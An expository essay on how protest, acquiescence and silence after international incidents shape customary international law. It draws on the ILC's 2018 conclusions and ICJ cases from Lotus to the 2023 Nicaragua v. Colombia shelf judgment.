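# Protest, acquiescence and silence after incidents in the making of customary international law

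## How customary law forms and what incidents add to it

Customary international law, or custom, is the unwritten part of international law. Its rules bind states because states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. No legislature passes these rules and no government signs them, so judges and legal advisers have to work out what custom requires from what states have done and said, and from how other states responded.

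The *Fisheries* case shows how other states' silence can support a legal claim. In 1869 Norway decreed that part of its coastal waters would be measured from a straight line between outlying islands instead of from the winding shore behind them, which put more sea under its control. France asked for an explanation, received one and did not pursue the matter. Britain, a maritime power with fishing interests in the area, made no formal objection for more than sixty years. When Britain finally took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears cases between states, the judges had a long record of Norwegian decrees and of other states' silence to consider. They ruled for Norway in 1951, finding that the attitude of other governments showed they had not thought the method unlawful.

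In 1951 the Court based a legal finding on the combined conduct of several governments, though nobody in 1869 had set out to make a rule of law. Much custom forms in roughly this way. The method leaves room for error because a government may keep quiet for reasons unrelated to law, and the later reader has to decide which acts and silences to count.

### Practice and acceptance as law

The most widely used guide to that reading is *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts. Its second conclusion contains the basic test, which is that a customary rule exists where there is a general practice that states accept as law. The first element, state practice, is what states do, say or deliberately refrain from doing. The second, acceptance as law (*opinio juris*), means that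 states regard the practice as legally required, permitted or prohibited.

Neither element is enough alone. Governments regularly roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but no one thinks the law requires it, so the Commission classes the habit as mere usage. A shared conviction that something ought to be the law, without practice, is only an aspiration. Some writers have tried to build custom from one element, for instance by treating practice only as evidence of what states believe. The Commission replies that neither states nor courts have adopted such theories. It also warns against inferring one element from the other. The same document may be evidence of both, but the lawyer has to examine it separately for each element. For example, a national court's judgment is an act of the state, and it may also contain the state's view of the law.

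Conclusion 8 requires practice to be widespread, representative and consistent. The Commission declined to set a number because opportunities to act differ greatly between fields. Every state conducts diplomatic relations, for example, but few have occasion to do some of the other things that custom regulates. Not every state has to participate, but the participants should include states that had a chance to apply the supposed rule. Among these should be the specially affected states, meaning those particularly involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned by the rule.

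Claims about custom often fail because state practice is inconsistent. In the *Fisheries* case, the United Kingdom relied on a supposed ten-mile limit against Norway, but the Court found no general rule because some states had adopted that limit and others a different one. A year earlier, in the *Asylum* case, Colombia had claimed the right to decide by itself that a Peruvian politician sheltering in its embassy in Lima was a political offender and so entitled to asylum. The Court found so much contradiction and political expediency in the Latin American record that it could not identify any constant usage accepted by states as law.

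In its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the International Court of Justice required only that states' conduct be consistent with a rule in general, not perfectly uniform. It said that departures should usually be treated as breaches of the rule, not as signs of a new one. If a state defends apparently forbidden conduct by pointing to an exception within the rule, its defence strengthens the rule, whether or not the exception covers the case. A lawyer therefore cannot judge whether a rule is weakening from the number of violations alone, and also needs to know what the violator said and how other states responded.

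The Commission requires no particular duration for a customary rule to form, but it says that some time must pass and that there is no such thing as "instant custom". The leading authority is the *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by equidistance, using a line on which every point is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. A 1958 convention contained this method, but West Germany had never ratified the convention, so its neighbours argued, among other things, that the method had become custom. The Court said that a short period did not in itself prevent a new customary rule from forming, but that practice within that period had to be "both extensive and virtually uniform" and show a general recognition of legal obligation. The majority did not find that the practice met these requirements.

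Judge Manfred Lachs disagreed, partly over how to interpret states' inaction. Thirty-nine states had joined the convention in about ten years. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Lachs*, Lachs (1969) argued that such low numbers seldom reflect states' views on a treaty's content, because constitutional procedures are slow, ministries have to consult one another, and governments put off what is not urgent. He compared two conventions that both codified existing law. The one on diplomatic relations, which every state needs daily, had drawn 77 acceptances in about seven years, while the one on the high seas had drawn only 42 in ten. Lachs may well have been right about the causes of delay, but failing to ratify is not evidence of acceptance either. His argument removes an objection to the supposed rule without supplying the practice that the majority was looking for.

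For the second element, Conclusion 9 requires that states follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation, as distinct from courtesy, convenience or political calculation. Complying with a treaty because it is a treaty does not count by itself. The Commission looks for acceptance both among the states engaging in the practice and among those in a position to react to it. Protest and silence matter in making custom because the second group's acceptance counts. If only the acting states' convictions counted, a few states could make rules for everyone. The Commission therefore looks for broad and representative acceptance with little or no objection, and it treats failure to react as evidence only where states were able to react and the circumstances called for it.

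### From "formation" to "identification"

The International Law Commission took six years to complete these conclusions. Its members are elected by the UN General Assembly and sit as individual experts rather than government delegates. Its task is to codify international law and promote its development. The Commission took up the subject in 2012 and made the British lawyer Michael Wood its Special Rapporteur, the member who writes the reports that the others debate. Wood wrote five reports. The third, from 2015, examined inaction in detail, according to the Commission's guide to the project, *Identification of customary international law*. The Commission adopted sixteen conclusions on first reading in 2016, gave governments until the start of 2018 to comment, and adopted the final text and commentaries that summer.

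The International Law Commission's project was first called "Formation and evidence of customary international law". In 2013 Wood proposed using "identification" instead, because "formation" had confused people about the project's scope. In his *Second report on Identification of customary international law*, Wood (2014) also mentioned that translators had trouble with "evidence". The International Law Commission (2013) recorded that members disagreed about how the two original terms were related. One view was that formation and evidence are opposites, since formation is a process over time and evidence concerns the state of the law at one moment. Several other members thought it impossible to separate them. As a compromise, the Commission states in its first commentary that lawyers cannot always identify a rule without looking at how it developed, but that the conclusions do not deal systematically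 with how rules emerge, change or end.

This limit is sensible for a judge, who has to decide a case on a certain date and needs to know whether a rule exists by then. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know how rules arise. When a state is the first to do something new, the Commission asks whether it acted out of a sense of legal right. But no customary right to do this particular thing exists yet, so the state is either mistaken about the law or making a claim that it hopes others will accept. Members of the Commission raised a version of this problem in 2013, when they asked whether acceptance as law could come before practice. The conclusions allow a lawyer to begin the enquiry with either element, but they leave open whether acceptance can come first when a rule forms. An account of formation has to trace the claim through the reactions of other states until it becomes reasonable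 to treat it as law, though there may be no exact point at which this happens.

The conclusions are not a treaty, though lawyers often rely on them. A United Nations report shows that the General Assembly's legal committee adopted the draft resolution on them without a vote. In December 2018 the Assembly "took note" of the conclusions, which falls well short of enacting them, and brought them to the attention of states and of anyone called upon to identify custom.

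Their influence comes from use. Bordin (2014), in *Reflections of Customary International Law*, observed that courts, tribunals and governments increasingly invoke the Commission's drafts as reflections of custom, although the Commission has no power to legislate. The Commission says its findings have particular value because of its mandate, thorough procedures and close dealings with states, but that their weight depends above all on how states receive them. The guide's authority therefore rests partly on the same sort of evidence that lawyers are meant to weigh when using the guide. This circularity is less damaging than it sounds, because the two-element test was already in the Court's case law before Wood started, and the conclusions are strongest where they restate it.

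### Incidents as a unit of study

Lawyers in the English and American tradition learn the law from decided cases, but few disputes between states reach a court. In the 1980s W. Michael Reisman, a professor at Yale Law School, proposed studying incidents instead, meaning particular events that test a rule and to which states can react. *International Incidents* (Reisman and Willard, 1988) collected papers from a 1984 Yale seminar whose title called the incident a "decision unit" in international law. Reisman and Willard argued that many standards of acceptable conduct between states come far less from judgments and statutes than lawyers tend to assume.

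To study an incident, a researcher establishes what happened, sets out the parties' legal positions, and follows the responses of governments and other influential actors until the matter is closed or forgotten. The researcher then infers from the outcome what those actors will tolerate in practice. One such study examined South Africa's military raids into neighbouring African states in May 1986. The method is useful because it can reveal a gap between official law and working law. A prohibition may remain unchanged in treaties and textbooks while governments regularly tolerate a certain kind of breach, and a lawyer who reads only the texts will give clients bad predictions.

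Criticism came quickly. In 1987 the *Yale Journal of International Law* published two assessments, one by Richard Falk on the validity of the genre and one by Derek Bowett with the phrase "New Genre or New Delusion" in its title. In *Whatever Happened to Gramsci?*, Klabbers (2015) reviewed much-heralded approaches to international law that had quietly disappeared, and found only faint later traces of the incident school.

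The most damaging objection concerns selection. Friction between states is constant, but scholars tend to study dramatic incidents involving well-known countries. A rule that every state quietly obeys produces no incident, so any set of incidents overrepresents conflict. Scholars must also choose which reactions to count. One who counts the statements of a few powerful governments may report general toleration where another who counts a General Assembly vote reports condemnation. And an outcome can reflect exhaustion or weakness as easily as consent.

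Better sampling may not solve all of this. In *The Two Codes on the Use of Force*, Hakimi and Cogan (2016) argue that two competing visions of the legal order govern cross-border force, each with its own policies, decision processes and advocates. On some questions, operations that are widely seen as unlawful are still tolerated or even supported. If Hakimi and Cogan are right, the single shared expectation that scholars look for behind an incident may not exist, and a scholar who claims to have found one has probably sided with one group of advocates.

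Still, the selection problem affects custom as a whole, not only Reisman's approach, because a court applying the two-element test also chooses its instances. The orthodox method adds checks on that choice. The instances must raise the same or similar issues, a requirement the Commission traces to the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, and they must come from a representative range of states. The reactions that can create or express custom are primarily those of states and, in certain cases, international organizations. The conduct of companies, campaign groups and private individuals matters only indirectly, for instance when states endorse it or respond to it. An incident study can supply good evidence under those checks. A single incident will hardly ever show that a rule exists, though it can show which states were willing to say that it does.

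### Protest, silence, acquiescence and estoppel

Four terms describe what the other states do or the legal effect of their conduct, and writers on custom do not always distinguish between them.

A state protests when it communicates that it regards another state's act or claim as unlawful or does not accept it. Silence is the absence of any publicly discernible reaction. It has no legal meaning by itself, since a silent government may agree, disagree, not know or not care.

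Acquiescence is acceptance inferred from silence when the circumstances called for an objection. Whether silence amounts to acquiescence is a legal judgment. Britain was silent about the Norwegian lines for decades, and the Court judged that this silence counted against it.

Estoppel bars a state from going back on a position when its clear words or conduct have led another state to rely on that position to its own detriment. Unlike acquiescence, estoppel requires this detriment. It operates between particular states and does not make a rule for others. Denmark and the Netherlands could not establish estoppel in the *North Sea* cases. They pointed to past West German statements and conduct that seemed to accept the 1958 convention, but the Court saw no evidence that either country had relied on these and changed its position for the worse as a result.

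## The acting state's conduct and the legal claim it makes

A government that learns of another state's act has to consider both the act and the acting state's legal claim, its assertion that the law permits, requires or forbids some conduct. The government may tolerate the act but reject the claim, or accept the claim as good law but deny that it applies to the facts. The claim usually matters more for custom, because without one, other states have no view of the law to accept or reject.

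### Breaches, excuses and new rights

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had to separate a state's acts from its legal claims. The United States had trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and had mined Nicaraguan ports. It had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation that prevented the judges from applying the UN Charter as a treaty, so they had to work out the customary rules on force and intervention.

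Custom forbids a state to intervene coercively in another's internal affairs, but the ICJ acknowledged that foreign governments had helped rebels in a number of recent cases. The court examined the reasons the intervening states gave, rather than simply counting these cases as practice, which might have suggested a new right to support an opposition whose cause seemed worthy. It said that a state's reliance on a new right or an unprecedented exception might "tend towards a modification" of custom if other states shared it in principle. It found that states had not justified their interventions by claiming such a right or exception.

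The United States had given reasons for intervening in Nicaragua, among them the country's ideology, armaments and foreign policy. In 1985 Congress had linked support for the contras to the charge that Nicaragua's government was moving towards a communist dictatorship. The Court treated these reasons as political, not legal. The only legal argument the United States had made was that it was helping Nicaragua's neighbours defend themselves against armed attack, an old exception to the ban on force. A right of "ideological intervention" would have been a striking innovation, and the Court said it could not attribute to states legal views that they do not themselves put forward. It applied the same standard to Nicaragua, which had often declared its sympathy with the opposition in El Salvador but had never argued that this gave it a right to intervene.

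The Court normally treats a departure from a rule as a breach, and a plea that an exception applies as support for the rule, so states cannot easily weaken a rule without arguing about it openly. But a rule may also last for decades because governments that ignore it still claim to accept it. Reisman wanted incident studies to expose this gap between what governments say and what they do. The Court did set a limit in 1986, when both parties largely agreed on what the rules were. The judges said that this agreement was not enough and that practice had to confirm the rule.

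The Court also drew conclusions from what the United States had not said. One question was whether a state may respond with force to an unlawful intervention when no armed attack has taken place. The United States had apparently never claimed such a right, and the Court said that it could take this as an indication of what the United States accepted as law. The Court was more cautious about the United States' failure to report its use of force to the Security Council. The UN Charter requires a state acting in self-defence to report at once. Customary law has no such requirement, but the Court said that a missing report might help to show whether the state itself believed that it was acting in self-defence.

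### One flight under four descriptions

Suppose a state flies a drone over its neighbour's territory, without permission, to photograph a damaged nuclear power station. The flight looks unlawful because every state has sovereignty over its own airspace, a principle that the ICJ described in 1986 as firmly established. If the neighbour and other states stay silent, what they could be accepting depends on what the acting state says about the flight.

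The government might announce that any state may overfly another to measure the danger from a nuclear accident. This is a claim to a new right, and the only one of the four accounts that silence could help turn into a general rule. In *State silence in international law*, a speech to European governments' legal advisers, Azaria (2026) reads the 1986 judgment as requiring a novel claim before custom can change, and adds that the claim must be consistent and determinate. If the foreign ministry claims the right for nuclear accidents and the defence ministry claims it for any environmental emergency, nobody can say which version a silent neighbour has agreed to, so the law does not change.

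Even a clear legal claim may fail. In 1946 the British navy swept mines from Albanian waters, and Britain later argued that a state could intervene in this way to secure evidence for an international tribunal. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, partly because such a right would in practice belong to the most powerful states.

If the government says that a storm blew the aircraft off course, it is not proposing new law, because international law already excuses a state when an irresistible force beyond its control leaves it unable to comply. A silent neighbour accepts, at most, that the excuse fits the facts. It may doubt even that but think the matter too small to pursue. By offering an excuse, the government has affirmed that it needed one, which slightly strengthens the rule against uninvited flights.

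It is not always clear whether a state is relying on an existing excuse or making a new claim. A government could argue that the storm excuse also covers an operator who merely expected bad weather and chose a shorter route. It would then be claiming a wider exception under the old name. The Court's words about unprecedented exceptions seem to cover this. Other states' silence might help to widen the exception, but only if they could tell that the government was claiming more than existing law allows.

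If the government denies that the aircraft was its own, it makes a factual claim and does not assert a legal right to fly, so other states, by staying silent, could accept only the denial. The International Law Commission says that breaches need not prevent a general practice from being established, particularly when the state concerned denies the violation or expresses support for the rule. A denial is weaker support than an open statement that the rule is binding, because a government may lie to avoid embarrassment or retaliation without thinking much about the law.

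Finally, the government may keep the flight secret. The International Law Commission says that other states must know of a practice before it can contribute to custom, so their silence about a flight they have not discovered is not acceptance. The Commission does not require the practice to be public, so a flight that the government disclosed privately to its neighbour could still contribute. If the neighbour instead detected the aircraft by radar, the flight would be known, but the government would still have made no legal claim, and the neighbour could react only to the breach. The same difficulty arises with covert cyber operations.

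Secrecy and denial make it harder for a state to rely later on its own conduct as evidence of a legal right. A hundred hidden flights might show that the state was able and willing to fly, but not that it had claimed a right to do so or that any other state had agreed to one. If it later discloses the flights and claims that they were lawful, other states have a claim to respond to only from that date. It would be unreasonable to treat their earlier silence as acceptance.

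### Restraint as practice

A state that obeys a ban on overflight stays out of its neighbour's airspace, which leaves little to observe. Most of the practice behind a prohibition is inaction of this kind. The International Law Commission therefore expects cases about prohibitions to depend mainly on whether states accept the inaction as law. It also insists that only deliberate abstention counts. The state must be conscious of refraining, and nobody may simply assume that it was. A landlocked country that has never laid a sea mine, for example, has probably not abstained deliberately. The Commission's own examples include not prosecuting foreign officials and not using force. Such abstention differs from failing to protest when another state acts.

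The leading case arose in August 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas in the Aegean, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that only the state whose flag a ship flies may try the ship's officers for a collision on the high seas. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor.

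France pointed out that other states rarely brought criminal prosecutions, and argued that states had thereby tacitly accepted the flag state's exclusive right. The judges doubted that the record was so clear. Even if it was, they said in 1927, it would show only that states had often abstained from prosecuting. Custom would require that they had abstained because they were conscious of a duty to do so. The judges split six to six, and Turkey won on the president's casting vote.

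The *Lotus* judgment is better known for its presumption of freedom. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution. The majority answered that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed, so France had to identify a rule forbidding the prosecution. Together, these two parts of the judgment make customary prohibitions hard to prove, because whoever asserts a prohibition has to prove it, and the most natural evidence, that states abstain from the conduct, is insufficient without proof of their reasons.

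It is less certain what the presumption gives the acting state. Baka's *The Logic of Absence in Customary International Law* reports an objection by the legal theorist Jörg Kammerhofer, who argues that a legal system consists of positive rules and that where none applies, a state's liberty to act is only a fact outside the law. On this view, a government that says "nothing forbids this" has not claimed a right. States that stay silent would be accepting, at most, that no prohibition exists yet, and they could agree to one later without taking away any legal right. The state may act whether or not its liberty is a legal right, but the distinction matters when someone later cites the silence as consent to a permanent entitlement.

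The ICJ considered a much larger body of abstention in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had asked it in December 1994 whether the threat or use of such weapons was ever lawful. No state had used one in war since 1945. Governments that considered the weapons illegal argued that this half-century of restraint was practice that states accepted as law. The nuclear powers and some of their allies replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence against an attack on their vital security interests. They said they had not used them since 1945 because the circumstances that might justify it had fortunately not arisen.

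The Court did not try to decide why each government had refrained from using nuclear weapons. It said it could not find a legal conviction because states were profoundly divided over whether non-use expressed one. A long series of General Assembly resolutions condemning the weapons did not establish one either, because many had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The judges saw an emerging legal conviction in the resolutions, but they also saw that adherence to nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing attack by threatening to use the weapons, was still strong.

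In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice concluded by eleven votes to three that neither custom nor treaty law contained a comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons as such. It found, on the president's casting vote, that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Some governments had invoked the *Lotus* presumption, but the Court gave it little weight because the nuclear powers before it accepted, or did not dispute, that the law of armed conflict restricted their freedom to act.

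The evidence against a prohibition was stronger in 1996 than in the *Lotus* case of 1927, because the most important abstaining states had given a non-legal reason for their restraint. In *Lotus*, the judges lacked proof of why states had refrained from prosecuting. The International Law Commission has since said more generally that conduct that happens to fit a rule may lose its effect if the state says at the time that no such rule exists. A government that refrains from acting but wants to keep its freedom to act can therefore say so.

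### Claims that states had not made

In a 2023 case between Nicaragua and Colombia, the Court seemed to require much less. The case concerned the continental shelf, which in law is the seabed whose resources a coastal state alone may exploit. A state is entitled to a shelf out to 200 nautical miles from its coast, whatever the geology. It may have an extended shelf beyond that if its landmass continues under the sea. Parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea submit the proposed limits of an extended shelf to a body of experts, the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (the "shelf commission").

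Nicaragua claimed an extended continental shelf that reached within 200 nautical miles of Colombia's coast. Colombia had not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so the International Court of Justice had to decide whether customary law allowed a state's extended shelf to enter another state's 200-mile area. The Court rejected Nicaragua's main request by thirteen votes to four.

The ICJ's *Delimitation of the Continental Shelf* (2023) bases this rule largely on claims that states had not made. The great majority of states filing with the shelf commission had chosen not to draw their limits within 200 miles of a neighbour's coast. The Court knew of only a few that had, and the neighbours had objected in those cases. It knew of no state outside the convention that had made such a claim, and it considered the practice sufficiently widespread and uniform. It conceded that non-legal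 considerations may have motivated the practice "in part", but held that its extent over a long period could still express acceptance as law.

The convention gave the judgment some support. A state that exploits its extended shelf generally has to make payments through the International Seabed Authority, the body that administers the seabed beyond national limits. The Court reasoned that these payments would make no sense if the seabed would otherwise have belonged to a neighbour. It inferred that the negotiators had assumed extended shelves would reach only into what would otherwise be international seabed. It acknowledged that the negotiators had apparently never debated whether an extended shelf could reach within 200 miles of another state's coast.

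#### The objection from motive

Nicaragua had argued that states stopped at the 200-mile line to avoid trouble. When a neighbour disputes a filing, the shelf commission may decline to consider it, so a state that claims a small disputed strip risks delay for its whole extended shelf. In the dissenting opinion *Delimitation of the Continental Shelf*, Tomka (2023) takes up this argument and complains that the Court gave its analysis of state practice a single paragraph. Tomka adds that states may also have wanted to avoid a diplomatic row, or may have thought the area not worth claiming. The record could not show which motive applied, because only the executive summaries of the filings are public. These give maps, coordinates and the treaty provisions relied on, but rarely reasons.

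His best example is Trinidad and Tobago. It had argued in an arbitration with Barbados that one state's extended shelf may overlap another's 200-mile zone. In 2009 it could not get Barbados to promise not to object to its filing, so it submitted one that did not depend on any area within 200 miles of Barbados. It kept its legal view throughout, but someone looking only at the map would count it as a state obeying the rule.

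Michael Wood, who had written the International Law Commission's reports on custom, argued for Colombia that practice may itself be evidence of legal conviction, especially where a state acts against its own interests. Nicaragua accepted this in principle. Colombia said it strained credulity to suppose that 31 states had given up valuable seabed for nothing. *Separate opinion of Judge Iwasawa* turns the argument into a presumption. States do not usually limit themselves when they believe they have a right, so when the law governs a subject and a state holds back, against its own interests, a court may presume that it felt legally bound. Iwasawa found that Nicaragua had offered nothing to rebut the presumption.

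The presumption is sensible in general. The International Law Commission likewise says that practice is more likely to reflect acceptance as law when it goes against a state's clear interests or burdens it heavily. But the presumption holds only if the abstention really is against the state's interests, and the filing procedure makes that doubtful. A government that gives up a disputed strip to get a quick decision on a much larger area has probably made a good bargain, and Trinidad and Tobago's filing shows that at least one government reasoned this way.

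Iwasawa also cites three filings as direct evidence of legal conviction. Indonesia listed the 200-mile shelf of Australia's Christmas Island among the constraints on its outer limit, and that wording sounds like a description of a legal boundary. Ecuador wrote in 2022 that it had acted with great caution to avoid any potential prejudice to Peru's maritime limits, and it had used similar words about Colombia in a joint filing with Costa Rica two years earlier. A state might write this because it felt legally bound, or only because it was being careful with a neighbour.

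Judge Charlesworth, who voted against the result, answers the objection differently. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Charlesworth* accepts that legal conviction lay behind the practice. It distinguishes the *Lotus* case, which concerned bare abstention, from this one, where many states had expressly ended their claims at a neighbour's 200-mile limit in a field that customary law plainly governs. This shows that the restraint was deliberate, but it is weaker evidence of why the states chose it, because a government anxious to avoid a protest would stop at the same line.

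Charlesworth disagreed with the majority about which rule the practice supported. Most filings stopped at the line without explanation, and neighbours who objected had said little about their legal grounds. States may have believed that no extended shelf can exist inside another state's 200 miles, as the majority held. Charlesworth thought it more likely that they believed the two entitlements could overlap, but that the extended shelf should in principle have no effect on where the boundary is drawn. If the entitlements did overlap, the Court would have had to go on and draw a boundary. So even when everyone agrees that states refrained because they thought the law required it, their restraint may fit more than one rule.

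#### How well the Court's inference holds

The concession about mixed motives does not in itself rule out custom. The International Law Commission excludes custom where practice rests *solely* on convenience or political expediency, and governments rarely act for only one reason. The Court still needed some reason to think that a sense of legal duty was among the motives. It relied largely on the extent and duration of the practice, which comes close to deducing legal conviction from the practice itself, something the Commission warns against. A 1984 precedent did allow judges to infer legal conviction from practice that is sufficiently extensive and convincing. Whether practice is convincing in this sense presumably depends on how well it excludes other explanations.

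Some of the evidence shows legal conviction better than the filings do. States outside the convention have no filing of their own to protect, so fear of losing a hearing cannot easily explain why none of them had claimed a neighbour's seabed. However, there are few such states, and they may have lacked suitable geology or wanted to avoid a quarrel. The neighbours' objections are more useful. Iwasawa treats them as good evidence of legal conviction among the states in a position to react, and the Commission also tells lawyers to look to those states. An objection shows at least that the neighbour did not accept the claim, but given what Charlesworth found, it may not show which legal rule the neighbour had in mind.

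The contrary evidence is harder to dismiss. Tomka lists ten states, including China, France, Russia and Bangladesh, whose filings or preliminary information covered areas within a neighbour's 200 miles. Adding positions that governments had taken in litigation and elsewhere, he counts up to twenty states that had accepted such overlaps, while Colombia's list of abstaining states had only about thirty. Judges differed on how much this mattered. JIIA (2023), a presentation from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, quotes another dissenter, Patrick Robinson, as accepting that the practice was sufficiently widespread and uniform. Tomka agreed that the relevant states were those able to make such a claim, and that a few inconsistencies would not defeat a general practice.

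Several governments had also explicitly stated the opposite legal view. France told Canada that its own claim off Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon broke no rule of international law. South Korea wrote that Japan could not use a shelf based on distance to cancel one based on geology. In 1996 the Court had declined to find a legal conviction because states disagreed openly about what their restraint meant. The division over the seabed was smaller, and no group of states had organised its defence policy around the opposing view, so the two results may be consistent. But the Court did not discuss these statements in its 2023 judgment, which weakens its finding on acceptance as law.

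The case makes unexplained restraint riskier for governments than it looked after the *Lotus* judgment. A state that holds back for convenience has good reason to record its legal view at the time, as Trinidad and Tobago did. Such a record may preserve the state's argument, but Trinidad and Tobago's did not stop the Court from finding a rule in 2023.

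## What protest does and what makes it effective

Trinidad and Tobago had its legal view on record, but the Court still found a general rule to the contrary. Recording an objection can nevertheless be useful. It can preserve the objecting state's own rights, it can help prevent a new claim from gaining the general acceptance that custom requires, and if a rule forms anyway, it may exempt the objector. A protest that is good enough for one of these purposes may be too vague or too late for another.

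### Preserving rights and blocking rules

Many writers on protest start from a 1953 article by I. C. MacGibbon in the *British Year Book of International Law*. Miyoshi, in *Protest and Acquiescence in Territorial Acquisition*, follows MacGibbon in stressing that a protest also records that the protesting state does not intend to give up its rights.

Protest has a modest effect. In 1953, during a dispute between Britain and France over the Minquiers and Ecrehos islets in the English Channel, British counsel told the International Court of Justice that a protest generally only records the protesting country's opinion. The other government does not have to stop what it is doing, and the protester may be wrong about the law.

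Protest helps a state later, if the other state argues that nobody objected. Alfaro (1962), in *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Alfaro*, stated the rule strictly in a case about a temple on the border between Cambodia and Thailand. He wrote that where states generally have to protest to preserve a right, a state that fails to do so cannot later claim the right before an international tribunal.

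Mexico avoided this result in the *Chamizal* arbitration of 1911, which Miyoshi describes. The United States claimed land that the Rio Grande had formed by flooding. Its claim rested partly on prescription, which means acquiring title through long and undisturbed possession. The three commissioners agreed that American possession could not give title because Mexico's diplomats had constantly challenged it. They did not blame Mexico for failing to occupy the land, because any attempt would have led to violence.

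In a dispute over a general rule, by contrast, the objector is one state among many, and its protest alone will rarely stop the rule from forming. The International Law Commission says that objections from a "significant number" of states can do so. The draft it sent to governments had said "substantial", and Israel complained in its comments that this might reverse the burden of proof, since the word could suggest that opponents had to assemble a large bloc. Israel was right that the burden lies with whoever asserts the rule, who must show that practice is general. Neither adjective sets a threshold for how many objections are enough.

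A state may use the same objection both to stop a rule from forming and to avoid being bound by it if it does form. For example, some governments opposed the emerging rule that let coastal states claim sovereignty over a belt of water up to 12 miles wide, known as the territorial sea. They may have hoped to keep the general limit at three, four or six miles, and in any case they did not want other states to enforce wider limits against them.

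### What each form of objection proves

A state may object in writing, orally or by its conduct, and the Commission sees no predetermined hierarchy among forms of practice. A diplomatic note is still the best proof that the other government knew of the objection, because it has a sender, a recipient and a date. An official has also usually drafted it with care. Santicola (2016), in *Legal Imperative?*, draws on a statement of principles by the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, to argue that a protest must be public and come from an authority competent to represent the state. Publicity probably matters less in a dispute between two states, where a confidential note gives the opponent enough notice. A government that wants to stop a general rule from forming has more reason to publish its objection, because other states cannot take account of one they have not seen.

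A public statement reaches everyone but is often less carefully considered. The International Law Commission gives less weight to remarks that officials make casually or in the heat of the moment, and may discount remarks by junior officials. A foreign minister's prepared public statement is therefore better evidence than a spokesperson's reply at a press briefing.

A vote in an international organization shows that a government supported or opposed a text, but not why. A government that accepts a resolution's legal content may still vote against the resolution because of one paragraph or the timing. An explanation of vote can supply the reason. In the General Assembly, delegates often give these explanations in committee and do not usually repeat them in plenary, so a researcher who reads only the plenary record can miss the legal part of an objection.

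A state that goes to court commits itself to a precise legal argument and accepts that it may lose, so litigation is strong evidence that it regards the matter as a legal one. But both states have to accept the court's jurisdiction, and many do not, so a failure to sue proves little.

The remaining form is contrary conduct, in which a state does what the other's claim forbids. In October 1946 Britain sent warships through the Corfu Channel although Albania had denied that they could pass without permission. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Britain did not have to refrain from exercising a right that Albania had unlawfully denied, but that this right did not cover its later minesweeping. Contrary conduct shows that a state takes its position seriously enough to accept some risk, but an observer may have to guess what the position is.

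Judge John Read thought that only physical action counted for much. In his dissent in the 1951 *Fisheries* case, he wrote that the convincing evidence of state practice lay in seizures of ships. Santicola points out that Read did not apply this view consistently. He discounted some Norwegian seizures of British trawlers because Britain had immediately protested, even though those protests were only words.

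### Legal and political condemnation

Two examples in the Commission's commentary show how much the wording of General Assembly resolutions can matter. In 1946 the Assembly affirmed that genocide "is a crime under international law", wording that the Commission takes as a sign that the Assembly meant to declare existing custom. The International Court of Justice found that later resolutions on nuclear weapons, which drew many negative votes, were a clear sign of "deep concern" but did not establish a legal conviction.

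A government that says "we are concerned" expresses unease, which is compatible with thinking the act lawful. "We condemn" is stronger politically but not necessarily legally, because a government can condemn an act as cruel or reckless without believing that it is illegal. A government that says "this violates international law" states a legal view, and its statement is more useful still if it identifies the rule. Diplomats often combine legal and political language. After the American destroyer USS *Lassen* sailed close to a Chinese-occupied reef in October 2015, China's foreign ministry said that the passage broke international and Chinese law. The next day it called the operation a "severe political provocation". A lawyer looking for evidence of custom would cite the first statement, although the second sounds angrier.

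A government can preserve its own rights by saying "we do not accept this" without giving reasons. But the reasons matter if the protest is to count as evidence of what the law is, because the same protest may be consistent with several rules, as Charlesworth found with the seabed objections.

Even a clearly worded statement can also carry less weight because of its context. In a case about American consular rights in Morocco, the Court found isolated expressions in the diplomatic correspondence that looked like admissions of the American claims. It declined to rely on them because, read as a whole, the correspondence showed that France and the United States were seeking a compromise and that neither intended to concede its legal position. The same caution should apply to a sharp sentence in an otherwise conciliatory exchange.

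### The Freedom of Navigation programme

The United States has run the best-documented programme of protest since 1979. It has never joined the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but accepts the convention's navigation rules as custom, so it has a particular interest in how other states' practice affects them. Its officials look for "excessive maritime claims", meaning laws or statements by which coastal states restrict navigation or overflight more than the United States thinks custom permits. The State Department protests through diplomatic channels, while the armed forces send ships and aircraft to do what the coastal state says they may not. According to the Department of War's *Annual Freedom of Navigation Report* for the year to September 2025, the aim is to prevent navigational rights from eroding "through acquiescence over time". (The Department of War is the name that the Department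 of Defense has used since September 2025.)

A diplomatic protest contests a claim by argument. In January 2007 the United States sent China a six-paragraph memorandum about military surveys in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a state controls fishing and other resources. The United States explicitly rejected China's demand for prior notification and gave detailed legal reasons.

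Whether a naval passage contests a coastal state's claim depends on how the ship behaves. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a territorial sea, which covers continuous and peaceful transit. If the coastal state requires warships to ask permission first, a warship contests the requirement by crossing without asking. But if the state claims a territorial sea where the law gives it none, innocent passage does not contest the claim, because a ship would behave the same way in a real territorial sea. The crew would have to do something that is lawful only outside one, such as launching a helicopter.

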